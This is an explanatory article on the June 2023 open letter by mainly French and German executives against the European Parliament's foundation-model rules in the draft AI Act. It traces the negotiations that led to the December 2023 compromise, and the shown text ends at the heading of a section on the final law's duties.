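# The June 2023 open letter from European executives against the draft AI Act

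## Who wrote the letter, who signed it and what law was on the table

On 30 June 2023 more than 150 European executives, investors and researchers published an open letter asking the EU's institutions to revise the draft AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Their main complaint concerned the rules for foundation models, the large AI models behind products such as ChatGPT. Two weeks earlier the European Parliament had voted to put legal duties on the developers of these models, and the signatories thought the duties would take away Europe's chance to build such models itself. Parliament's lead negotiators rejected the letter. But by November France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, and the law that the institutions agreed in December 2023 was less strict than Parliament's text. It has been in force since August 2024.

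### How the EU makes a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts proposals for EU laws. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, in which the governments of the 27 member states negotiate and vote, each prepare an amended version. Negotiators from both then meet the Commission in closed sessions known as trilogues to seek a compromise between the three texts. Parliament and the Council must both vote to approve the result before it becomes law.

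A member called a rapporteur steers a bill through Parliament and negotiates on its behalf. The AI Act had two, the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache and the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei. In the Council, a law of this kind needs the votes of at least 15 governments representing 65 per cent of the EU's population, so large countries have a lot of influence. France and Germany together have about a third of the EU's people.

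When Parliament votes on its position before the trilogues, it therefore makes no law. It settles what its negotiators will ask for.

### Three drafts and a model with no fixed use

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and took what it called a risk-based approach, with more duties for riskier uses of AI. A few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, would be illegal. Others, such as screening job applications, would count as high-risk, and companies supplying systems for them would have to meet requirements such as those on data quality and technical documentation. Most AI systems would face few or no rules.

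This works well enough for a product with one job, but a foundation model can do many. Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term for a model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks, and Parliament largely adopted their definition. The same model can write birthday poems and rank job applicants, and only the second use is high-risk. Suppose a small firm builds the ranking tool on a model it licenses from a large developer. If duties follow the use, the small firm has to answer for training data it has never seen, while the developer, who knows what went into the model, has no duties to the regulator. If the law instead treats the model as high-risk because somebody might rank applicants with it, the developer has to meet the high-risk requirements for writing poems as well. Every version of the AI Act had to settle somewhere between these two results.

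"General-purpose AI" is an older and looser term than "foundation model". It describes AI that people can use for many purposes, and in the early drafts it referred to whole systems rather than the models inside them. ChatGPT is such a system, and the GPT model it runs on is a foundation model. In the final law, the term "general-purpose AI models" mostly covers what people in 2023 called foundation models.

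By the end of June 2023 there were three positions on the table.

The Commission's 2021 draft was the lightest, largely because its officials wrote it before ChatGPT existed. It effectively exempted the developers of general-purpose AI from several of the law's requirements, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*, which presents a policy brief by researchers who wanted stricter rules.

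The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, about a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the press release *Council of EU* (2022), certain high-risk requirements would also apply to general-purpose AI systems that end up inside a high-risk system, but not directly. The Commission would first have to hold a consultation, carry out a detailed impact assessment and then set out how the requirements should work for such systems in an implementing act, a secondary rule that fills in the details of a law. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, a report by a Brussels group that tracks corporate lobbying and is openly hostile to it, attributes the decision to postpone the details to an intense push by the large technology companies.

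Parliament took the longest to settle its position and went the furthest in regulating general-purpose AI. In March 2023 the two rapporteurs proposed to class AI systems that produce complex texts without human oversight as high-risk, which would have covered ChatGPT regardless of its use. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, objected that this "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all". The rapporteurs dropped the idea, and the text that followed left general-purpose AI outside the high-risk class by default. A new Article 28b created a separate regime for foundation models, whose providers would have to address foreseeable risks and, for generative models, disclose AI-made content and the use of copyrighted training data. *AI Act*, the European Parliament's announcement of the committee vote in May, records 84 votes in favour, 7 against and 12 abstentions. On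 14 June the full Parliament adopted the position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and the first trilogue took place the same evening, as IAPP's *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward* reported.

Only Parliament's text put duties directly on the maker of a foundation model, whatever the model was for, and the signatories objected to this text in particular. When they wrote, all three versions were still under negotiation, and Parliament's negotiators could no longer decide the matter alone.

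### The letter

The letter, titled "Artificial Intelligence: Europe's chance to rejoin the technological avant-garde", became public on Friday 30 June 2023 through the Financial Times and the German business daily Handelsblatt. The English version, *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission*, is also addressed to Parliament and the European Council. It should have named the Council of ministers, which took part in the trilogues, instead of the European Council. The European Council is the summit of heads of state and government, which sets the EU's general direction and does not negotiate laws. *Business Leaders Sound the Alarm*, Krempl and Hahn's report for the German technology site heise, names the correct institution.

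There was also a German version, the *Offener Brief an die Vertreter der Europäischen Kommission*, with the same signatories but somewhat different wording. In English, the signatories warn that heavy regulation "could" drive innovative companies abroad; in German, they write that it very probably will. In English, they call a duty of care in model development, the labelling of AI-generated content and safety tests before release "requirements that must be enforced". The German version replaces the duty of care with transparency and calls the three things essential aspects that one must of course examine, so it is a weaker endorsement of binding safety tests.

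Neither version carries an author's name. Corporate Europe Observatory gives three initiators, and the Reuters report that VOA published as *Proposed EU AI Limits Criticized* also speaks of three organisers:

- Cédric O, until 2022 the French government's secretary of state for digital affairs;
- René Obermann, chairman of the aircraft maker Airbus and a former head of Deutsche Telekom;
- Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, founding partner of La Famiglia, a German venture capital fund.

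The letter lists its signatories alphabetically, and nothing in it sets the three apart from the others. Cédric O told Reuters that the group was "principally aiming at the European Parliament version".

### The signatures

Some press reports put the number of signatories at more than 150, others at more than 160. The list has 163 names, each with an institution and a position.

Just under half of the signatories, around 80, belong to large or long-established companies. These include heavy industry (Siemens, Schaeffler, Safran, Covestro), several food and drink companies (Danone, Dr. Oetker, Pernod Ricard), and companies in energy, telecoms, retail and publishing. About 55 more are founders or managers of start-ups and younger technology firms, from the travel companies BlaBlaCar and FlixBus to small AI businesses such as Dust and Gladia. Roughly a dozen come from venture funds and banks.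 Another dozen come from associations and similar bodies, including the French employers' federation MEDEF, the start-up lobby France Digitale and the German AI Association, whose chairman and chief executive both signed. These figures are approximate, since some people fit into two groups.

Few of the signatories were academics. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia of the Sorbonne and Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, signed without a company affiliation. Antonio Krüger signed as head of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known AI scientists, signed as both chief AI scientist at Meta and professor at New York University.

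Roughly 90 of the signatories came from French institutions and 60 from German ones. About a dozen came from the rest of the world: a few Dutch and Norwegian executives, a Spanish board member, a Swiss industrialist and some people based in London. The list includes no companies from Poland or from Italy, the EU's third-largest economy, although the chief executive of Renault was Italian. The letter was mainly a Franco-German initiative, so "European executives" overstates its breadth. This was not necessarily a weakness, because the French and German governments had the most votes in the Council, and many of the signatories ran companies that no French or German minister could easily ignore.

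The well-known company names need more care, because the people behind them hold very different posts.

| Organisation | Who signed | Did its chief executive sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens | Roland Busch, chief executive; Jim Hagemann Snabe, chairman | Yes |
| Renault | Luca de Meo, chief executive; Luc Julia, chief scientific officer | Yes |
| Deutsche Telekom | Timotheus Höttges, chief executive | Yes |
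| Carrefour | Alexandre Bompard, chairman and chief executive | Yes |
| Airbus | René Obermann, chairman; Catherine Guillouard and Amparo Moraleda, board members | No |
| Heineken | Michel de Carvalho, executive director | No |
| Continental | Wolfgang Reitzle, chairman of the supervisory board | No |
| Peugeot | Charles Peugeot, member of the owner family | No |
| Bitkom, the German digital industry association | Achim Berg, former president | No |
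| Meta | Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist | No |
| Mistral AI | Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, founders | Yes |

The list is not always reliable about signatories' positions. It describes Busch as "Chairman & CEO" of Siemens, even though Snabe appears further down as chairman, and it gives "Heineken Holding N.V." as the position of Hermann Hauser, a founder of the British chip designer ARM.

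Of all these organisations, Mistral AI had the most direct stake. The company had launched in Paris in May 2023 and had already raised 105 million euros to develop large language models, the kind of foundation model that works with text. Corporate Europe Observatory describes it as France's hope for a "European ChatGPT". All three founders signed. Cédric O, by then a co-founding adviser to the company, signed only as "Former Secretary of State in charge of digital, France", so the list linked three of the four to Mistral.

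Germany's nearest equivalent was Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that Jonas Andrulis had co-founded in 2019 and that built language models for businesses and public authorities. Neither Andrulis nor anyone else from Aleph Alpha is on the list of signatories, though the company became so prominent in the German debate that autumn that it is easy to assume he signed. He may have disagreed with the letter or been busy, or the organisers may never have asked him, so his absence is weak evidence of his views.

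The large American developers are also nearly absent. No one signed for OpenAI, Google or Microsoft, and LeCun was the only signatory from Meta. AP's *Executives urge Europe to rethink its world-leading AI rules* (2023) notes that he had not signed a statement a month earlier in which hundreds of scientists and executives, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, warned that AI might threaten humanity's survival.

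Apart from Mistral and Meta, hardly any of the better-known companies on the list trained large foundation models. Carrefour and Dr. Oetker were going to buy such models, or products built on them. Their executives could reasonably worry about prices, choice and dependence on American suppliers, but the obligations in Article 28b did not apply to them as buyers.

### What a signature commits a company to

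The letter does not legally bind its signatories or their employers. The signatories speak as "engaged stakeholders of the European economic sector" and never claim to write on behalf of their employers. They promise no money and accept no other obligation. None of them says that their own company will leave Europe, and the warning about companies moving abroad refers to "highly innovative companies" in general.

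Whether a politician can take a signature as the company's view depends on who signs. A chief executive runs the company and can tell its lobbyists to argue the same case in Brussels, so when Busch or de Meo signs under his title, a minister will take the letter as the view of Siemens or Renault and will usually be right. A chairman in Obermann's position oversees the management but does not direct its daily work. An ordinary board member is even less involved, and a former president of an association speaks for himself. A chief scientist may not speak for the company either, since large technology companies employ several people whose public opinions about regulation differ from those of the legal department.

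Much of the coverage did not distinguish between these cases. The Financial Times' *European companies sound alarm over draft AI law* reported that dozens of Europe's largest companies had spoken out, and gave Siemens and Airbus as examples. The headline of The Decoder's *More than 150 European companies* (2023) counted every signature as a company, and Corporate Europe Observatory also wrote of a letter signed by 150 European companies. Toh, in *‘Serious concerns’: Top companies raise alarm over Europe’s proposed AI law*, counted Airbus among the firms whose top managers had signed, although all three Airbus signatories sat on its board and its chief executive, Guillaume Faury, had not signed. Krempl and Hahn listed Bitkom among the organisations behind the appeal based on the signature of a man who no longer led it. When Reuters asked Renault and Meta for comment on the day, neither company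 answered immediately.

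## The letter's arguments and the lawmakers' replies

The body of the letter is only about 600 words long, and its argument has four steps:

1. Parliament's text would regulate foundation models heavily, whatever people use them for.
2. Companies that develop or implement such models would face disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks.
3. Innovative companies could therefore move abroad, and investors could withdraw their capital from European AI.
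4. The result would be a "critical productivity gap" between Europe and the United States.

The least developed part of the letter's argument is the step from departing developers to a productivity gap. A French retailer can become more productive using either an American or a French model, so losing European developers would not by itself hold back the companies that use AI. It would hold them back if American developers also kept their models out of Europe, or if most of the gains went to the countries that build the models, but the signatories argue neither point. They compare generative AI to the Internet and the silicon chip, and expect the states with the most powerful language models to have "a decisive competitive advantage". They add that such models will replace search engines and become people's daily assistants, and so will shape culture as well as the economy. These are reasons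 to want European developers, but they have more to do with political independence than with productivity.

### What the signatories accepted and proposed

The signatories call the need for regulation "undeniable". In the English version, they also accept that a duty of care, standard labels for AI content and safety tests before release should be binding. They object to detailed rules in the law itself and to a "rigid compliance logic" because, they argue, "we know very little about the real risks", business models or applications of generative AI.

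The signatories propose that the law state only broad principles, in a risk-based approach. A dedicated EU regulatory body of experts would put the principles into practice and keep adapting them as the technology and its risks develop. The signatories want the EU to design this procedure "in dialogue with the economy", by which they presumably mean business. They also want a transatlantic framework that would create a "legally binding level playing field" with the United States.

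Some press reports described the proposal incorrectly. Krempl and Hahn wrote that the signatories considered industry self-regulation sufficient for the duty of care, the labels and the safety tests. The English text contains no such statement, and it calls for an EU regulator, which is close to the opposite. The Decoder reported a call for a body of "industry experts". The signatories wanted experts but did not say that these should come from industry, and being consulted by a regulator is different from staffing it. The Next Web's *European companies hate the EU’s new AI rules* (2023) described the proposal correctly on the day.

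### Article 28b, duty by duty

The text Parliament adopted is on EUR-Lex, the EU's online legal database. Article 28b applied to every provider of a foundation model before the model went on the EU market, whether the provider sold it on its own, built it into a product, offered it as an online service or released it under an open-source licence. The article set seven duties for all foundation models and three more for generative ones.

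| Duty | What the provider would have had to do | Mainly disclosure or conduct? |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Find and reduce foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and basic rights, to the environment, and to democracy and the rule of law; document those that remain | Conduct |
| Data | Use only datasets under suitable controls, including checks of the sources and of possible biases | Conduct |
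| Model quality | Reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (how well people can correct the model), safety and cybersecurity, and test for them extensively | Conduct |
| Energy | Follow standards for saving energy and resources, once these exist, and make consumption measurable | Conduct |
| Documentation | Write technical documentation and clear instructions for companies that build on the model; keep the documentation for ten years | Disclosure |
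| Quality management | Run an internal system that ensures and records compliance | Conduct |
| Registration | Enter the model in an EU database, with its data sources, capabilities, risks, computing power and test results | Disclosure |
| AI labels (generative models) | Make clear to people that they are dealing with AI | Disclosure |
| Illegal content (generative models) | Train the model with adequate safeguards against output that breaks EU law | Conduct |
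| Copyright (generative models) | Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted training data | Disclosure |

The signatories were right that these duties applied regardless of use. Cédric O told Reuters that Parliament had moved "from a risk-based approach to a technology-based approach" (Mukherjee, 2023), which fairly describes what triggered the duties. Parliament argued in the recitals, the explanatory part of the text, that a foundation model's developer should carry part of the responsibility because companies that build on the model have no control over its development.

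It is harder to say whether this amounts to heavy regulation. The German AI Association, whose leaders signed the letter, went too far when it complained that Parliament was placing foundation models under general suspicion, as if they were high-risk applications. According to the recitals, the duties "do not amount to considering foundation models as high risk AI systems", and Article 28b did not require a conformity assessment, the formal check that high-risk systems must pass before going on sale. Parliament thought too few people knew how to do such a check on a foundation model, and relied on the developers' own evaluations, with outside experts if possible. Still, high-risk systems had comparable duties on data, documentation, quality management and registration.

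The signatories' own position also has a problem, because they accepted that some rules should apply regardless of use. They agreed to safety tests before the release of new models and a duty of care in model development, both of which bind the developer before anyone knows what customers will do with the model. The remaining dispute was over how many such rules there should be, and whether the law itself or a regulator should spell them out.

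Even on this point, the draft was closer to the letter's proposal than the letter suggests. Much of Article 28b used broad terms such as "appropriate levels" and left the details to technical standards and the state of the art, so a developer could not know in advance what level of interpretability a regulator would consider appropriate. A law made up only of broad principles would have the same problem until the expert body had worked out the details.

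### Costs and liability

The signatories do not estimate how much money or staff a developer would need to comply, or compare that burden with the cost of training a model or the harm the rules might prevent. Without such a comparison, their description of the burden as "disproportionate" is an assertion, though it may have been correct for some companies.

The best argument for the letter's position is that the draft would have burdened small developers more than large ones. Parliament's definition of a foundation model set no threshold for company size or computing power, so a start-up would have had the same duties as Google. Documentation and quality management would have taken a larger share of the budget at a company of 20 people than at one of 100,000. The letter does not make this argument or mention company size.

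The fines had a similar effect. The maximum for breaching Article 28b was 10 million euros or 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher, so every company with turnover below 500 million euros faced the same 10 million euro maximum. For Mistral, that was almost a tenth of the 105 million euros it had raised. Authorities would have had to take a company's size into account, and a fine near the maximum seems unlikely for a start-up, but an investor would have had to consider the possibility. The fine of up to 7 per cent of turnover that Toh mentioned in her report on the letter was for prohibited practices such as social scoring, not breaches of Article 28b.

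"Liability risks" can also mean claims for damages. Article 28b created no new right to compensation, which was still governed by other laws such as the Product Liability Directive. But Parliament's text prohibited contracts that shift fines and related litigation costs to another company, so a developer could not have passed them on to its customers.

The signatories claim that the costs would also fall on companies "implementing" such systems, a word that describes most of the firms on the list better than "developing" does. The claim is weak for these firms, because companies that only bought such systems had no duties under Article 28b. A retailer that adapted someone else's model into its own generative system and supplied that system could be subject to the three additional duties for generative models. But it would also have received documentation and instructions from the developer,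 and if it used the model in a high-risk system, the developer would have had to help it comply. Parliament's text moved some of the work from the users of foundation models to their makers, which should have reduced costs for a company like Carrefour.

### How far developers were from compliance

The day after Parliament's vote, researchers at Stanford University published a first measurement of compliance with the draft, *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023). They found 22 requirements for foundation model providers in the text and chose the 12 that they could assess from public information. They scored ten providers from 0 to 4 on each requirement, for a maximum of 48 points.

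BLOOM, an openly available model from Hugging Face and the BigScience research project, came first with 36 points. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, had 25. Aleph Alpha came last with 5, just behind the American developer Anthropic with 7, as Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* reported. Mistral, which had not yet released a model, was not among the ten providers. Most providers did badly on copyright, energy use, risk mitigation and testing, and none explained why it could not mitigate the remaining risks. The researchers later added a note that the scores describe June 2023 only.

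Every provider would have had to make changes, and the only German one would have had to change the most, which fits the signatories' worry about European developers. The total also understates how much providers would have had to change to comply fully, because the researchers left out some of the most demanding requirements for lack of information.

The scores do not measure what compliance would have cost. A developer that has tested its model thoroughly but published nothing would score badly on testing, as would one that has never tested its model at all, but the first only needs to publish a report while the second needs to build a testing team. Some disclosures are also quick to write but risky for the developer. A summary of copyrighted training data may help rights holders identify whom to sue and competitors identify which data to collect.

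Bommasani and colleagues considered compliance feasible. Taking the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on each requirement gives a total of 42 out of 48, so at least one of the two was already doing most of what the 12 requirements involved. They thought the extra work would often be minimal compared with building and supplying the model. Their view is an expert judgement rather than a calculation, and it is more convincing for OpenAI than for a start-up. But it is better evidence than anything in the letter, and it counts against the claim that the costs would be disproportionate for developers in general.

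### The replies from Parliament and industry

Tudorache rejected the letter on the day it appeared. He told Reuters he was convinced that the signatories had not read the text carefully and had reacted "on the stimulus of a few who have a vested interest". He told CNN that an "aggressive lobby of a few" was drawing in other serious companies. He also said that the signatories' only concrete suggestions were already in the draft.

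Nobody can check which signatories had read the draft Act. Parliament had adopted more than 700 amendments, and probably few of the 163 signatories had gone through them. But the letter's complaint that Article 28b applied regardless of use was accurate, so its drafters evidently knew the main point of the text. Tudorache's remark about vested interests is also plausible, given Cédric O's link to Mistral and the small number of signatories who trained models themselves. But it does not refute their argument, since people with a financial interest can be right about a law's drawbacks.

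Only his claim about the proposals can be checked against the text, and it is about half right. He named three things that the draft already contained: an industry-led process for standards, "governance with industry at the table", and a light transparency regime.

Parliament wanted the Commission to request the first standards within two months of the law's entry into force, and companies could use them to demonstrate compliance. "Industry-led" somewhat overstates industry's role, since Parliament had asked for a balanced representation of interests and industry would have taken part alongside researchers, trade unions and civil society.

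The draft's governance provisions came fairly close to what the signatories wanted. Parliament's text created an independent AI Office, which would hold regular dialogue with the developers of foundation models and have an advisory forum that included industry and start-ups. The signatories had asked for an EU body that would itself put the law's principles into practice, but the AI Office would mainly have monitored, advised and coordinated, while national authorities imposed the fines. The draft did not include their central proposal, a law confined to such principles, or a transatlantic framework, apart from some general language about cooperation with other countries.

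Tudorache was wrong to describe the regime as one that asks for transparency, because only four of the ten duties in Article 28b are mainly about disclosure. The others concern how a developer selects data, reduces risks, tests and secures the model, saves energy, manages quality and prevents illegal output. A company could be completely open about a model with poor cybersecurity and still break one of these rules. Tudorache ended his list with the words "Nothing else", which may refer to the signatories' suggestions or to the duties in the draft. Krempl and Hahn took him to mean the duties, but on either reading he left out most of Article 28b. He had good arguments for the duties, but by presenting them as transparency alone he made it easier for the signatories to say that Parliament was playing down its own text.

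Benifei was milder and did not comment on the signatories' motives. He told CNN that Parliament would listen to all concerns but had "a firm commitment to deliver clear and enforceable rules", and that these need not hinder innovation. The letter is weak on enforceability, because an authority can hardly fine a company for violating a broad principle until someone has defined what the principle requires.

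Parts of European industry viewed the draft more favourably than the signatories did. The trade association DigitalEurope, whose members include SAP and Ericsson, had published a statement two weeks before the letter, on the day of Parliament's vote. *'A text we can work with'* (DIGITALEUROPE, 2023) welcomed self-assessment by companies and, for general-purpose AI, the placing of most obligations on those who deploy it for high-risk uses. It criticised additional assessments of fundamental rights and sustainability, and called for long transition periods and test environments in every member state. The statement responded to the whole AI Act and not to the letter, and a text that companies can work with may still need revision. But the association represented large technology companies that would have to comply with the law, and it did not predict an exodus of companies.

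### Firms and capital since 2023

The forecast that companies would leave had a weakness, because Article 28b applied to any provider that put a foundation model on the EU market, wherever the provider was based. A French developer that moved to California would still have had to meet the same duties to serve European customers. It could have gained an advantage by launching its models in America first and dealing with Europe later, but it could only have escaped the rules completely by giving up the EU market. Sam Altman had threatened in May 2023 to withdraw ChatGPT from Europe if compliance became too difficult, but by the time the letter appeared, he had said that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

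Mistral was still a French company in September 2026 and was attracting foreign capital. That month it raised 3 billion euros at a valuation of more than 21 billion, according to its *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. The 3 billion is almost 29 times what Mistral had raised by the time of the letter. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, reports that the South Korean electronics company Samsung led the round and the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund co-led it. She calls it the largest equity round in European technology. Mistral's valuation still trails those of its American rivals, as Kobie (2026) notes in *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round*.

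One company's success is weak evidence about start-ups that relocated early or were never founded. A low valuation relative to American competitors is not evidence against the AI Act, because the American developers were far ahead before the law existed.

The rules that the signatories attacked never took effect, because the EU replaced Article 28b with lighter duties before the law was final. In June 2026 Parliament approved a further simplification of the AI Act, which several political groups still thought too timid, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. A supporter of the letter can therefore argue that Mistral stayed and found investors because the EU changed course, and the record to 2026 cannot refute this.

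Mistral's financing in the weeks before the letter is a small piece of evidence. Parliament's committees had approved Article 28b in May 2023, yet by the end of June investors had financed the company, which had no product. The investors may have thought the duties bearable or expected the governments in the Council to soften them.

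## From the letter to the December 2023 compromise

Spain took over the Council's rotating presidency on 1 July 2023, the day after the letter appeared, and negotiated with Parliament on behalf of the 27 governments for the rest of the year. Belgium would take over in January, and the negotiators needed a deal by about February because European elections were due in June 2024. They made progress on less disputed parts of the law, such as the duties of companies supplying high-risk systems, but the rules for foundation models remained unresolved until the autumn.

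### The tiered approach

The Brussels news site Euractiv reported that the Spanish presidency circulated a paper on 17 October with possible compromises on foundation models and other open points. At a trilogue a week later, the negotiators moved towards a tiered approach, with light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most capable. Kohn and van Neerven (2023) write in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* that Parliament thereby gave up its plan to apply the same rules to every foundation model. The heavier duties would mainly have affected American companies.

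This addressed part of the case against Article 28b, because a start-up would no longer have had the same duties as Google. The signatories' objection to rules that apply regardless of use still held, because even the light duties depended on the model rather than on what customers did with it.

On 30 October the economy ministers of France, Germany and Italy met in Rome with industry to discuss cooperation on AI. They welcomed the planned law but wanted an "innovation-friendly" approach, according to The Peninsula's *Italy, France, Germany back 'innovation-friendly' approach to AI* (2023). Meta.mk's *Europeans to join forces to compete against US and China on AI* reported that they also warned against excessive regulation.

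The Spanish presidency nevertheless drafted legal text for the tiered approach in the first week of November. Every provider of a foundation model would have had to document the model's capabilities and limits and show that it complied with copyright law. Providers of "high-impact" models would also have had to register them in an EU database, assess their systemic risks and submit to audits. The presidency wanted the Commission alone to investigate compliance with some of these duties and enforce them, with the power to demand access to a model, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023).

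The main unresolved question between the institutions was how to identify a high-impact model. The Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria within 18 months of the law's entry into force. Parliament thought this too important to delegate and wanted the criteria in the law itself. On 8 November, the two rapporteurs' offices sent other members a first list of criteria.

### The breakdown in November

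The next day, 9 November, officials from the member states met in the Council's telecommunications working party. France, Germany and Italy opposed any rules for foundation models. Parliament's negotiators then walked out of a technical meeting with the presidency.

Accounts differ on the date of the walkout. Kohn and van Neerven describe it as the early end of the Council working party meeting on 9 November, but Parliament has no seat in the Council's working parties. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* places the dispute at a technical meeting on Friday 10 November. Table.Media's *AI Act: negotiations in technical trilogue canceled* (2023) also reports that Parliament's side left that Friday, because the presidency had no clear negotiating mandate. There were probably two meetings on consecutive days.

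Several member states, including France and Germany, objected that a second ranking, based on the capability of the underlying model, would depart from the law's risk-based approach (Mangin, *'AI Act', co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*).

Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member Axel Voss, told IAPP that on the Friday he would have put the law's chance of passing at 10 per cent at most. By the following Wednesday he thought it was about even. The same day, Benifei said that one way out might be to leave the rules for foundation models to later implementing acts, but that he did not want this.

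### What the three governments proposed

On 18 November 2023, the governments of Italy, France and Germany circulated a joint non-paper, or informal position paper, titled *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. The paper starts from the principle that the law "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". The governments accepted rules for general-purpose AI systems. For the foundation models inside them, they opposed "un-tested norms" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

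Each developer would have had to publish a model card, a short technical description of its model. The governments said it could include the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the intended use and limitations, the results of bias studies, and the results of security tests by people trying to break the model. Everything else would have been left to codes of conduct, which could follow principles that the G7 countries had agreed that autumn. An AI governance body "could" help write guidelines and check the cards, and companies could report developers who broke a code.

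No sanctions would have applied at first. The governments would have considered them only after an observation period of unspecified length, if developers had repeatedly broken the codes' transparency rules without correcting the problem, and only after an impact assessment. Because this condition covers only transparency, a developer that published an accurate card for an unsafe model would not have faced a fine, even after the observation period.

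The proposal was partly sensible, because nobody could say with confidence in 2023 how to measure the interpretability of a large language model, and a law that prescribes the wrong test is slow to correct. Model cards would also have given a small company that builds on someone else's model some of the information it needs. But if the card revealed a serious flaw, the small company could do little except choose another model, because only the developer can retrain the original. The governments did not explain who would deal with such flaws. They also rejected a two-tier approach without giving a separate reason, so a start-up and OpenAI would have had the same duty to publish a card.

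Kohn and van Neerven call the governments' position a U-turn, as does Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. It was a U-turn compared with the October talks, but the Council's formal position of December 2022 had covered general-purpose AI systems without a separate regime for the models inside them. In this respect, the non-paper was closer to the governments' agreed position than the Spanish draft was.

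Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide", according to Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). An unnamed Parliament official called the non-paper "a declaration of war", as reported in Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023).

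The Commission offered a compromise the next day. It kept the two tiers but weakened the duties, and it replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". All providers would have had to publish model cards. Models with systemic risk would have come under additional monitoring, and the Commission initially wanted to identify them by the computing power used in training. Codes of practice would have explained how to comply, but the draft contained no sanctions. Negotiators from the three institutions discussed the compromise on 21 November without reaching agreement, but it became the new basis for the talks.

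### Industry letters and the case for binding duties

Business associations supported the three governments. The German and French industry federations, BDI and MEDEF, wrote to the negotiators to oppose two-tier regulation, as Table.Media reported on 17 November. MEDEF's president had signed the June letter.

On 23 November, the trade association DigitalEurope and 32 others published *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023). They supported limiting the rules for foundation models to transparency and argued that nobody could measure what makes a model "high-impact". They also asked the negotiators not to regulate Europe's new developers "out of existence" or force them to leave. DigitalEurope had not warned of this in June. The signatories included associations from Italy and Poland, two countries with no companies on the June list. Bitkom also signed, this time through its serving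 chief executive.

Their statement, unlike the June letter, includes an estimate that a company with 50 employees could pay well over 300,000 euros to comply with the AI Act for a single product. The figure comes from a study supporting the impact assessment for the Commission's original proposal, which had no rules for foundation models. It may be a good reason to simplify the requirements for AI products, but it does not show what the disputed duties would have cost.

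Another November letter, the *Joint letter from European industry players*, asked the negotiators to regulate general-purpose AI only in high-risk applications. It called mandatory external testing regardless of risk unworkable and preferred benchmark tests whose details experts would settle later. On 27 November, six technology associations, among them BSA and CCIA, whose members include large American companies, then complained about unclear definitions and additional copyright rules.

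Smaller companies did not all agree. According to Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, whose members would benefit if developers did more of the compliance work, wanted requirements for foundation models.

The Stanford researchers proposed their own two-tier compromise. In the lower tier, developers would have published a report on matters such as data sources, computing power, risks and test results. The researchers rated most items in the report as adding minimal cost, and data sources, data summaries and risks as adding "some cost". Their ratings left out legal staff, a real gap given the risk of lawsuits over training data. They also challenged developers to name the specific duties that would be expensive. For the most influential models, they wanted external audits, adversarial testing and reports of harmful incidents, but admitted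 that they could not confidently estimate what these would cost.

They also counted Philipp Hacker, the law professor who had signed the June letter, among the academics who favoured requirements for foundation models. This position is consistent with the letter, which had called for enforced safety tests.

Netzwerk Autorenrechte, a German-speaking network of 15 associations representing 16,500 authors and translators, wrote to Chancellor Olaf Scholz and two of his ministers on 21 November. In its *Offener Brief zur Haltung Deutschlands zur geplanten KI-Grundverordnung*, the network accused the government of protecting companies that had trained their models on books without consent. The non-paper's examples of what belongs in a model card did not include training data, which gave the authors grounds for concern.

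AI experts warned the German government on 28 November that a law that did not cover foundation models would be "a historic failure". Jascha Bareis quotes their letter in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) and asks how a rule can be mandatory if nobody enforces it. He also argues that the three governments would have shifted compliance costs from a few developers to the thousands of companies and public agencies that use their models. The June signatories had claimed the opposite, that Parliament's text would burden companies "implementing" AI.

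### The final talks

By late November both sides had made concessions but had not reached agreement. Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that at a technical meeting on 27 November, Parliament's negotiators accepted a code of conduct, provided that some binding duties accompanied it. All developers would have had to give technical information to the companies building on their models. Models with systemic risk would also have needed evaluation, testing and cybersecurity. The Spanish presidency replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct.

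The last trilogue began on Wednesday 6 December and, after a break, ended with a political agreement overnight into Saturday 9 December. According to IAPP, the negotiators disagreed strongly about police use of AI towards the end of the session. Foundation models were no longer the hardest topic.

Parliament secured binding duties for all general-purpose AI models and heavier ones for models with systemic risk. In return, it dropped most of Article 28b for other models. The three governments obtained a large role for codes of practice, but not the self-regulation they had proposed. The agreement also kept the Commission's new terminology and its use of computing power to identify systemic risk.

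CCIA predicted "an exodus of European AI companies" (Meyer, 2023, *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act*). The vice president of the European AI Forum, which represents AI entrepreneurs, expected the provisions for smaller companies to strengthen European start-ups. Consumer advocates complained that the law would leave virtual assistants largely unregulated.

### The duties in the final law

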